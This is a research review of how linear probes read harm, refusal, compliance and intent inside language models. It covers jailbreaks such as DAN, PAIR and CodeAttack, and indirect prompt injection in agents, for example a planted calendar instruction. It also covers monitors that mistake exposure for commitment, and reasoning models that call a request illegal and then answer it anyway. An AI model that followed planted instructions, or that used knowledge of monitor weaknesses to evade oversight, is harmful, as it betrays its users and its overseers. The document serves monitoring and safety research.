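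The same paper shows that the choice of examples can easily make the two directions look identical. In GPT-OSS-20B, harm and refusal directions taken at the last instruction token had a cosine of 0.977, but they were computed from overlapping sets of prompts, which almost guaranteed a high cosine. A refusal direction taken later in the prompt had a cosine of only 0.16 with the harm direction.

### Is the nearest cluster a belief?

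Zhao and colleagues call the cluster closer to an activation the model's "belief" about harm or refusal. That term is too strong, because the method assigns a belief even where the model may have made no judgement. Every prompt is closer to one of the two clusters, including a recipe or a string of random letters. The inversion task gives some evidence that the model uses the harm information, but it tests the direction rather than individual readings.

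They also found that harm directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) later extracted refusal directions for eleven categories in two models. Steering along any of them produced refusals about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

An example illustrates what variation between categories does to a probe. Suppose ten categories each have a harm direction of length 1, and any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.3. A probe that uses their average has a cosine with each of them of

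√((1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10) = 0.61

so it picks up 61% of the shift that a harmful prompt causes along its own category's direction. For an eleventh category, related to the others in the same way but absent from the training data, the figure is 0.3/0.61, or 49%. A threshold set on the ten familiar categories could miss many prompts from the new one.

We would also expect the direction to vary in this way if the probe were detecting the topic of a request. If the model made a single judgement of harm for both fraud and violence, we might expect one direction for both. Different directions could mean that the model judges each category separately, or that the probe detects the topic along with any judgement.

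### The same split in other models

Other experiments have found harm and refusal in different parts of the network. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts were most distinct at layer 9, where their average scores were 0.95 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is an AUROC of about 0.75, a fairly weak harm signal. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

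*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and their AUROC didn't systematically rise after the later training. That training mainly strengthened the part of the computation that produces refusals. A probe that works in a base model is unlikely to depend on a learned tendency to refuse, although it could still depend on the topic of the request.

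Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a stronger harm signal leads to refusal. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the harm direction, but *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very strong steering along its axis for recognising harm didn't increase refusals. The difference may come from how the directions were built. Zhao and colleagues subtracted activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, which keeps any trace of refusal already present at that token, whereas *Knowing without Acting* used a method meant to find an axis separate from refusal.

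### Following both directions into the reply

Zhao and colleagues measured both directions before the model had written anything. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the measurements to the first 32 tokens of the reply, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To get harmful answers for comparison, they removed the refusal direction so that the models answered harmful prompts. They then subtracted average activations:

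harm direction in the reply = harmful answers − benign answers

refusal direction in the reply = refusals − harmful answers

The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of reply to harmful prompts, so the topic of the prompt shouldn't affect it much. The topic could affect the harm direction more, because the benign answers were replies to different, harmless prompts.

The team used these directions to study successful jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. At a late layer of Llama, three kinds of jailbreak gave three different patterns:

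| Jailbreak | Harm score on the prompt | Refusal score on the prompt | Both scores during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | high | low | high |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | below zero | high | high |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | low | low | moderate on harm, weaker on refusal |

The DAN jailbreak fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the harm signal remains but the refusal signal does not. With the PAIR jailbreak, the refusal signal remains and the harm signal does not, so a harm probe reading only the prompt would miss the attack, and a refusal probe would wrongly predict a refusal. In Qwen, both attacks had moderate to high scores on the harm and refusal directions, so the patterns depend on the model as well as the attack.

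Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it failed to recognise the prompt as harmful. They may be right, but a probe applied during writing could be detecting the harmful words already written. The researchers also took each prompt type's score at the token where it peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

The high refusal scores are stranger, since the models were complying. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal arrives too late to change the reply. Alternatively, the refusal direction may not measure a tendency to refuse at that point. In Qwen, the harm and refusal directions in the reply had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so a harmful reply would raise both scores even if the model had no tendency to refuse. The corresponding similarity in Llama was 0.27.

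The answer also depends on the probe's layer. In Llama, the two prompt directions overlapped most around layer 12 and least in the late layers. A probe at layer 12 could easily respond to both harm and refusal, even if a probe at layer 27 could separate them on the same prompt.

### Training the two directions to rise together

If a model can register harm without refusing, one remedy is to train it so that the two signals occur together. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty for each harmful prompt:

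penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and m is a target value. The penalty is zero once both cosines reach m. On harmless prompts, the training penalised any positive cosine with either direction. It applied the same penalties during the reply, and also taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

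| Model | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after | XSTest refusals, before | XSTest refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 9.2% | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% | 13.3% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also lowered the average attack success rate across four kinds of jailbreak, to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, but it raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts to 23.9% and 33.9%. So the penalties seem to have helped the models refuse more selectively.

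Fine-tuning reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues say this is because their method strengthens an existing harm signal, and prompts hidden in code produce hardly any. Their explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment doesn't prove that the fine-tuned models refuse *because* of the harm signal. The penalty raises the two scores separately and doesn't require one to cause the other.

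Fine-tuning made the harm and refusal directions much more closely aligned in the trained layers and those after them. A probe that mostly read harm before fine-tuning could read a mixture of harm and refusal afterwards, so a developer would have to test it again.

### Harmful requests that the model answers

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the harm clusters. It flags a prompt if the activation is closer to the harmful cluster, whatever the model is about to do. It caught 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. All these prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. But Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse.

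Qwen2 had complied with these requests, so the probe can't have been reading a coming refusal. The 75% is therefore also direct evidence that a probe can detect harm in a request the model will carry out, although part of what it detects may be topic, as with the other harm directions.

When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harm signal barely changed. The signal from Llorente-Saguer's probes also barely changed in models edited not to refuse. This kind of detector can therefore still screen requests after such tampering, but it can't predict what the altered model will do.

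Refusals also differ between models in ways that a prompt's harmfulness can't explain. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and measured how often each failed to refuse some 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Across prompts, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 for models that shared an initial training run, but only 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data. Each prompt was equally harmful for every model, so a probe that read harm perfectly would give it the same score in all of them and miss these differences.

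The gap between judgement and action also appears in tests without a probe. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens, and separately asked them whether anything on the same pages should stop them from confirming an action. The agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, and they had answered "STOP" for 81% to 89% of the ones they carried out. Some "STOP" answers were poor judgements, since agents that didn't reason before answering also gave that answer for 38% to 44% of the harmless versions.

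## Can a probe predict whether the model will comply?

A model's disposition to comply with a request is q, the share of many sampled replies that would carry out the request, so it can range from 0 to 1.

An evaluation that samples one reply per prompt can easily be wrong about whether the model will comply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply gave the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts. Outcomes also flipped between refusal and compliance at a rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory nothing should flip, but small rounding differences between runs can change which token is most probable. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt for a benchmark, and ten or more before a decision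 about deployment.

Low rates of harmful answers matter too. If q = 0.1, a majority vote over many replies would classify the model as refusing, but a user who asks ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Why the request has to stay the same

Even when a test includes only harmful requests, a probe can succeed by detecting the topic alone, because models comply with some kinds of harmful request more than others. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 requests about picking locks and 10 of 100 about poisons. A probe that can only tell locks from poisons would have an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting which requests the model answers.

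*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested whether classifiers could predict a response's safety from the prompt alone. It used text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from a text. The AUROC was 0.68–0.73 on one dataset and 0.74–0.83 on another. On matched data, it fell to 0.52–0.55 for the first dataset and to exactly 0.5 for the second, where each prompt had both a safe and an unsafe response.

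Holding the request fixed removes this shortcut, but it also limits where a researcher can put the probe. A probe on the prompt gives every reply to that prompt the same score, so predicting which replies will be harmful requires a probe on activations from after the model has started writing. Testing whether a probe can read q from the prompt requires a different experiment, with many requests that are equally harmful and on the same topic but that the model answers at different rates. Researchers would need to sample many replies to each request, and none of the studies below did so.

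### A hundred replies to one prompt

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) held the request constant by sampling 100 replies to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models at temperature 0.8. They chose models that sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because a probe has nothing to predict if a model always does the same thing. Another language model labelled each reply. The researchers recorded activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the label.

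The probes had high AUROCs in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The signal was strongest in Llama's late layers and in Gemma's early and middle ones. It was much weaker in Mistral-7B, although the researchers warn that one outcome was much more common than the other there. With 100 replies, this makes a considerable difference. The AUROC of a classifier that is only guessing varies by chance with a standard deviation of

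√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of replies with each outcome. This is 0.058 for an even split and 0.097 for a split of 10 to 90. The strong results need some caution as well. Llama has 32 layers, and the team probed three kinds of activation at four tokens, which makes 384 probes, and the best of 384 will look better than it is.

The topic, the harmfulness of the request and the user's intent didn't vary, so these probes must have been reading something else, which may have been the words the model had just written. At the first token of the reply, the activations in two runs can differ only if the model drew different first tokens. A table listing each first token and how often the model complied after it would therefore predict the outcome at least as well as any probe. By the tenth token, a person might see that a refusal has begun. Gautam and colleagues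 report no classifier that used the same few words, so their experiment doesn't show that the activations gave an earlier warning than the text.

It shows that the outcome was often predictable within ten tokens in two of the models. A probe would produce this result if it detected either the change in q after each draw or the word "cannot".

### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor more time to predict the answer. But the text of that reasoning may not reliably predict the answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a model that wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions.

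The researchers collected the model's chains of thought on harmful requests from three benchmarks and cut each chain off after every sentence. At each cut, they had the model answer immediately, and an automated judge labelled the answer safe or unsafe. Their probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's activation at the last token before the cut, reduced to 50 numbers.

The researchers compared the probe with several readers of the text, using the F1 score for safe answers. F1 combines precision, the share of answers predicted safe that were safe, with recall, the share of safe answers that the reader identified. These are the results for s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, out of 100:

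| Reader | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the right overall rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the reasoning text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| A classifier of harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Seven computer science graduate students tried the same task on 60 examples. Those who had first studied 100 labelled examples scored 52, and the others scored 57. The first group said they had picked up on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. Both groups were right more than three quarters of the time, but up to 75% of the answers in these datasets were unsafe, so always predicting "unsafe" would have been right about as often.

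The probe's lead is less consistent than it looks in the table. F1 depends on a threshold, and nobody had tuned the harmful-text classifier for this task. By area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the classifier slightly beat the probe on one reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (53.2 to 52.7) and clearly beat it on another (61.1 to 54.2) when it scored the reasoning paragraph by paragraph. On the s1.1 models, the probe stayed ahead by both measures.

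A larger problem is that the requests varied. The probe's F1 was already about 50 when it read the activations before any reasoning, and it rose to between 75 and 80 by the end. Guessing scores about 27, so nearly half of the improvement over guessing could come from the request alone. A better test would be whether the probe correctly ranks the safe and unsafe answers to a single prompt. Chan and colleagues had the data for this, because they cut the reasoning for each prompt at about 33 points and generated a new answer after each cut.

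They also found that probes trained on answers given immediately after a cut predicted answers many sentences ahead better than probes trained to do so. They suggest that the model may largely settle its answer early. The training data could also explain this, since it has far more examples of immediate answers than of answers at any particular distance ahead. They acknowledge that their results may be only correlational.

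#### Following the score token by token

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, scored every token of the prompt and reasoning in seven models, and called the resulting sequence of scores a probe trajectory. A probe that used only the current token was unstable: its score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Pooling activations by taking each feature's highest value so far raised the average AUROC for predicting a harmful answer from 0.720 without pooling to 0.925.

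Pooled probes trained on each model's own answers reached AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.972. The best language model judge, which read the reasoning text, reached between 0.750 and 0.878, depending on the model it was judging. The main comparison did not include a text classifier trained on the same answers, so the probes had the advantage of training on the outcome.

One result from Chrabąszcz and colleagues makes it harder to interpret the probes as reading a disposition. They also trained probes by inserting existing texts into a template that asked the model whether the text was harmful, with labels that came from the dataset and did not depend on the model's behaviour. On the five Llama and Qwen models, these probes predicted harmful answers almost as well as probes trained on the model's own behaviour, with AUROCs at most 0.026 lower. The researchers conclude that the probes learned the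 concept of harmfulness. If so, recognising harmful material was enough to predict most of the harmful answers, which is unsurprising on a test set that mixes harmful and harmless prompts. On the two Gemma models, the template probes' AUROCs were 0.10 to 0.12 lower, though the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers pooled activations by averaging.

They then trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, including its average, its trend and where it ended. In the 34 combinations of model and data where the original probe had an AUROC below 0.70, this classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. Some of the original probes were very poor. On a dataset called Aegis, one Gemma probe had an AUROC of 0.307, and reversing its scores would have raised this to 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802 without training on Aegis, so reversing the scores can't account for all of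 the improvement.

Accuracy for harmful answers rose gradually as the model reasoned. This could mean that the model becomes disposed to answer harmfully during the reasoning, or that the probe detects harmful text as the model writes it. Cases where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful are the most useful for distinguishing these explanations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the original probe and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40% of these cases.

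#### Safe and unsafe reasoning after the same prompt

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 170 pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. Both examples in a pair had the same prompt, so the prompt's topic couldn't explain a difference in activations. They subtracted the average activation for unsafe reasoning from the average for safe reasoning to get an initial direction. Many pairs began with the same words, and the activations can't differ until the words do, so only pairs that had already diverged contributed to this direction. They then adjusted the direction so that adding it to the activations made safe continuations more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

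In an 8-billion-parameter model, they added this safety direction once, at the third token of the reasoning, and let the model continue freely. The share of harmful prompts that led to fully safe reasoning and a safe answer rose from 29% to 82%. The researchers then separated the change in activations from the change in the next word:

- Replacing only the next token with the one that the edited model would have written gave about 98% of the improvement.
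- Keeping the edited activation but forcing the model to write the original next token gave almost none.

The activation at that point therefore affected the answer almost entirely through the model's choice of one word, which anyone could read once the model had written it. The AUROC of the team's probes for unsafe output also poorly predicted where an edit would work. It rose from the prompt to the fifth token of the reasoning, while the same edit had a large effect at the second to sixth tokens and a much smaller effect after that.

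### Exposure and commitment in an agent

Agents that use tools raise a similar problem. An agent may read an email or calendar entry in which an attacker has planted instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A monitor might detect that planted instructions are present, which is called exposure, or predict that the agent will follow them, which Sinha (2026) calls commitment. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha argues that researchers have often confused the two.

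In the main experiment, Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks. In one task, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first. Sinha combined each task with six attacker goals, for a total of 240 attacked cases, and also ran each task without an attack. Sinha labeled a case unsafe if the agent called a tool that served the attacker's goal.

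| Group | Cases | Planted instructions | Unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | no | no |
| Attacked but safe | 99 | yes | no |
| Unsafe | 141 | yes | yes |

Each case had three steps, with the tool call at the third, so a monitor could give at most two steps' warning. Sinha trained a simple probe on layer 20 to separate the unsafe cases from all the rest. It checked which group's average was closer to each activation. This is the obvious way to train a detector of unsafe actions. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.736.

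That figure averages two very different comparisons. Of the 139 cases without an unsafe action, 40 were clean and 99 were attacked. Among attacked cases, the probe separated unsafe from safe with an AUROC of 0.629. The overall figure then implies almost perfect separation of unsafe cases from clean ones:

(40 × 1.00 + 99 × 0.629) / 139 = 0.736

When Sinha compared the attacked-but-safe cases with the clean ones, the probe ranked every attacked case above every clean one, for an AUROC of 1.000. Among attacked cases, it predicted the coming action with an AUROC of 0.672, using only the two steps before the tool call. The probe flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the agent acted, but it also flagged all 99 attacked cases in which the agent stayed safe and 18 of the 40 clean ones. An alarm on an attacked case therefore had a Bayes factor of exactly 1, which means it gave no evidence about whether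 the agent would act unsafely. This experiment is a real example of the problem with the invented probe for intent, which fired just as often on sensitive but innocent cases.

#### Changing what the probe learns from

Sinha then trained new probes only on attacked cases, 141 unsafe and 99 safe, using only the steps before the action. Because every case had been exposed to the attack, the probes couldn't use exposure to tell them apart. The AUROC rose to 0.763 for the same simple type of probe and to 0.853 for logistic regression. The activations therefore did contain information that separated unsafe from safe cases, but the original comparison had trained the probe to detect exposure instead.

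Part of the probe's 0.853 AUROC came from recognising the task. Each office task appeared with six attacker goals, so random splits put the same task in both the training and test data, and some tasks may make agents easier to mislead. When Sinha kept each task entirely on one side of the split, the AUROC fell to 0.795. The attacker's goal mattered less. When Sinha left each goal out of training in turn, the probe scored between 0.81 and 0.95, while a predictor given only the goal could reach at most 0.63.

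These scores are good enough to rank cases but not to block unsafe actions without many false alarms. At the threshold where the logistic probe caught 90% of the unsafe actions, it also flagged 34% of the attacked-but-safe cases. The AUROC was 0.878 two steps before the action and 0.871 one step before, although one might expect it to rise if the probe were tracking a decision as it formed.

"Commitment" is therefore a label for what happened later, and the experiment doesn't show that the agent had committed itself at the earlier steps. Nor does it measure a disposition in the full sense. Sinha always took the most probable token, so each case has one outcome, and a case in which the agent was barely inclined to obey the attacker gets the same label as one in which it was nearly certain to. The planted instructions and tasks also varied between cases. Comparing unsafe with safe attacked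 cases holds exposure fixed, but not the request. (Later experiments go further and match the tasks themselves, changing only whether the agent has permission to act.)

#### Two more model families and a text baseline

Sinha repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B with two attack wordings, for 480 attacked cases each. For all three models, Sinha also trained a text classifier on the same visible context that the agent received. The classifier used TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to rare ones.

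| AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unsafe against all the rest: exposure | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.957 |
| Trained on unsafe against all the rest: coming action | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.785 |
| Trained on attacked cases: coming action | 0.853 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| The same, with tasks kept apart | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.905 |
| TF-IDF text classifier: coming action | 0.855 | 0.945 | 0.921 |
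| The same, with tasks kept apart | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.905 |

Probes trained on the original comparison learned different things in different models. On Mistral, the probe predicted actions fairly well but ranked exposure backwards, giving clean cases higher scores than attacked ones in which the agent behaved safely. Sinha points out that 313 of Mistral's 353 cases without an unsafe action were attacked, so detecting exposure would have helped the probe much less than on Qwen. A perfect exposure detector would score 0.64 at separating unsafe cases from the rest on Qwen, but only 0.56 on Mistral. But the mixture of cases can't be the whole explanation, because on OLMo 279 of 319 such cases were attacked, almost the same proportion as on Mistral, and the probe learned to detect both exposure and the coming action.

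This variation makes it risky to apply the Qwen conclusion to any other model. A probe trained on unsafe cases against everything else might be an exposure detector, but only a test on attacked cases would show this. Retraining on attacked cases worked in all three families. Sinha suggests that this difference in training may explain why some teams found that probes fail to predict actions.

The text classifier matched the logistic probe almost exactly on Qwen, with a difference of 0.003 and a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.050. With tasks kept apart, the probe led by 0.015 on Qwen and 0.050 on Mistral, but had no lead on OLMo. Naive Bayes, a weaker text classifier, scored only 0.673 on Qwen with tasks kept apart. Had it been the only baseline, the probe's 0.795 would have looked like good evidence for reading activations.

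New data didn't settle whether the probes predict unsafe actions better than a text classifier does. Sinha tested the Qwen monitors on four other attack wordings and on a set of travel tasks. The simple probe scored 0.756 on the wordings and 0.837 on the travel tasks, the text classifier 0.794 and 0.717, and the logistic probe, which had been the best on familiar data, only 0.572 and 0.684. On the two sets combined, which contained only 48 unsafe actions, the simple probe and the text classifier were again nearly equal, at 0.724 and 0.723. The activations had a clear advantage only at detecting exposure, for which the best text classifier scored 0.908.

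#### Asking the model what it will do

Sinha also gave Qwen the same context and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that planted instructions were present and how likely it was to comply with them. Its ratings for the presence of planted instructions were almost perfect. Its predictions of whether it would comply had an AUROC of only 0.615, and 0.442 on the other attack wordings, which is slightly worse than guessing.

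The model may have forecast poorly only because it hadn't learned which kinds of case it gets wrong. The probe and the text classifier were trained on 240 labelled outcomes, while the model was given none. A word counter with the same training did as well as the probe, so the model's poor forecast isn't good evidence that the activations contain a decision it can't report. Sinha therefore limits the claim to forecasts made without examples by one small model.

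Another attempt to read the signal through written descriptions also did badly. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into text. Classifiers trained on these descriptions predicted unsafe actions with an AUROC of 0.570, or 0.704 when Sinha combined three descriptions of each activation. The descriptions were unreliable. One, from a clean case about the yoga calendar, mentioned a savings balance that appeared nowhere in the task.

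### What it means when the text predicts just as well

Anyone with a copy of the model could compute its activations from the text, so in one sense the text always contains the signal a probe reads. If a signal had to be absent from the text to count as evidence of an inner state, no probe could provide such evidence.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which used probes to predict later events in stories, notes that when a probe beats a text classifier, the result shows an advantage over that classifier but doesn't show that the text lacks the information. A more capable reader of the text might match the probe.

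The probe scores about the same as TF-IDF, a word-counting classifier, which is still a serious problem for the claim that the probe reads a disposition. TF-IDF has no access to the agent's activations and can only learn which words tend to precede an unsafe action. We would expect an AUROC of around 0.85 whether the probe were detecting an inclination to obey the attacker or the same words as TF-IDF. In Machery's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the score is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

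The probe could still be reading an inner state, because two classifiers with equal AUROCs can make different mistakes, in which case each uses information that the other lacks. To test this, one can add activations to the best available classifier that doesn't use them and see whether it improves. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) did this for probes that predict how sensitive a model is to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The probe beat a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word frequencies, by 0.11. But it was statistically indistinguishable from a classifier fitted to the model's uncertainty about its output, a signal that takes less compute to obtain.

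For a fair comparison, a text classifier must also read everything the model has read. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes on a model that decides whether to intervene were only modestly better than a TF-IDF classifier before the model had reasoned, and much better afterwards. The paper takes this as a sign that information about the decision appears during the reasoning. That may be true, but the TF-IDF classifier read only the input, not the model's reasoning. A classifier that read both might have done as well as the probes.

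A probe that predicts compliance can also be compared with the model's own behaviour. Mishra and colleagues set their harm monitors to the same false-alarm rate as the models' refusals. A score taken at the last template token caught 43.9% of harmful prompts, 7.4 percentage points more than the refusals did. But monitors at that position caught only 15% to 20% of the harmful prompts that the models went on to answer. Llama Guard 3, which uses only the text, caught 19% of these.

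Probes sometimes outperform classifiers that use only the text. On XSTest, where alarming words make word counts a poor guide to whether a request is harmful, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. Their lead on OR-Bench was between 0.03 and 0.20. However, these probes were recognising harmful requests, and no comparable experiment has tested whether probes can predict compliance when the wording is equally uninformative about it.

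Removing the features a probe reads can provide evidence of whether the model uses them, which the probe's accuracy can't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activations into separate features and identified which ones a probe relied on and which ones most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features in both groups changed the model's answers far more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. The same test could be run on a compliance probe, and the result wouldn't depend on how well a text classifier scored.

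Sinha's data could also be used to test, without intervening, whether a probe's predictions depend on the model as well as the text. On the same 240 combinations of task and attack, Qwen took the unsafe action in 141 cases and OLMo in 100, so the two models must have behaved differently in at least 41. A text classifier gives a case the same score for both models. If each model's probe matched its own model's behaviour in the cases where the two differed, the text alone could not explain the match.

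## Can a probe read an action the model is about to take?

Intent requires a plan as well as a disposition. Coding agents are a good place to look for plans because they act one command at a time, and anyone can check what each command did to the files. Sarfati, in work for the company Goodfire, concluded that a probe for file overwrites follows the model's intent. To assess that conclusion, we need to know what an intention involves beyond predictable behaviour.

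### What an intention does

"I'm going to miss the last train" can be a prediction or a statement of intention. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes the two by how the speaker would justify the remark. Someone making a prediction would give evidence, such as a late bus, while someone who intends to miss the train would give a reason for doing so, such as wanting to stay at a party.

Predictions and intentions also fail differently. A prediction that doesn't come true was wrong, but a person can intend to do something and still not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes her example of a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, but if the man's own list says butter, the mistake is in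 his shopping.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) examines what intentions do for people who have to plan. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening has settled on doing so and won't normally reconsider unless something relevant changes. They still have to work out how to get to the airport, and their other plans rule out some options, such as an afternoon limousine when they are meeting a friend that afternoon. When the time comes, they will at least try to catch the flight. Alonso's *Intending, Settling, and Relying* (2017) distinguishes between settling the matter in the person's mind, which an intention does, and settling what happens in the world, which it tends to do but may fail to.

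Bratman describes intentions by the roles they play, so researchers can look for a state that plays the same roles in a language model without deciding whether the model has a mind.

| What an intention does | What to test in a model |
|---|---|
| Settles what to do | Replies sampled from the same point agree on the act, and altering the state changes the act |
| Persists | The state lasts over later tokens and steps unless something relevant changes |
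| Guides the choice of means | Altering the state also changes the steps that lead up to the act |
| Can go unfulfilled | The state is there before attempts that fail as well as attempts that succeed |

In 1990 the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque turned Bratman's account into a formal logic for artificial agents. In their version, agents also track whether they have succeeded and tend to try again if they haven't. The agents don't have to intend every side effect they expect.

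Some philosophers would reject the search for an inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a deep division between theories on which an intention is a mental state and theories on which it isn't. Anscombe, who belongs to the second group, argued that calling an action intentional doesn't refer to any extra feature that accompanies it. If she was right, a probe could at best find something that usually accompanies intentional action. The tests in the table would still be worth running, since an operator wants to know what the state does, whether or not it counts as an intention.

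### Predictable outcomes that nobody planned

Probes can predict unintended results. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes to tell whether an agent's current code passes its tests or has broken something that used to work, with AUROCs of up to 0.83. An agent seldom means to break a working feature while fixing a bug, so a probe that detects the damage isn't reading a plan to cause it.

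*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to write earlier text that prepares for it. This is a version of the third test in the table.

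In one task, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an", not "a". They found internal features that represented "accountant" before either word appeared. Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made it much more likely. Most of the effect disappeared when they froze the model's other features, so it must have passed through intermediate steps rather than coming directly from an association between the two words. But here the model was planning only one word ahead. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom prepared the line for it.

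Rhymes also show that a probe can find a plan in a place where the model doesn't use it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet and trained probes on the activations at the line break that follows it. In the largest models of three families, these probes could predict the rhyming word about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models still used the last word of the first line, and replacing the activation at that word did change the rhyme. A probe at the line break would have seemed equally good at detecting plans in all three models.

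### An overwrite or a choice of tool?

Sarfati's agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters. It worked on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of tasks from public software projects, and could make up to 40 tool calls per task. The user asked it to fix the bug in some episodes, and in others asked only for a diagnosis, written in a new file, and forbade changes to existing files. A call counted as an overwrite if it changed or removed a file that existed when the episode began.

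In the first round, the agent had one tool for editing files and another, bash, for running commands. A probe trained on these episodes had an AUROC of 0.981 on 273 new calls. But the agent used the editing tool for 561 of its 579 overwrites and bash for almost all its harmless calls. A predictor based only on which tool the agent was about to use had an AUROC of 0.959, so the probe's score was little evidence that it detected anything beyond the choice of tool.

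Sarfati also compared the 18 overwrites made through bash with 530 other bash commands. The probe scored 0.968 on these, and a direction fitted only to the choice of tool scored 0.919. Sarfati treats the second figure as a sign of the same problem, and estimates that the signal specific to overwriting scores 0.875. However, all these commands used bash, so the choice of tool can't have separated them. The direction probably detects editing, which bash overwrites share with calls to the editing tool. If so, 0.875 is too low an estimate.

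Esakkiraja and colleagues showed that an approaching tool call is simple to detect, so other probes for harmful actions could easily have the same problem. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found the signal across most layers and token positions in nearly every model it tested. Sinha warns that a probe trained on attacked and clean cases may detect only that a tool call is coming.

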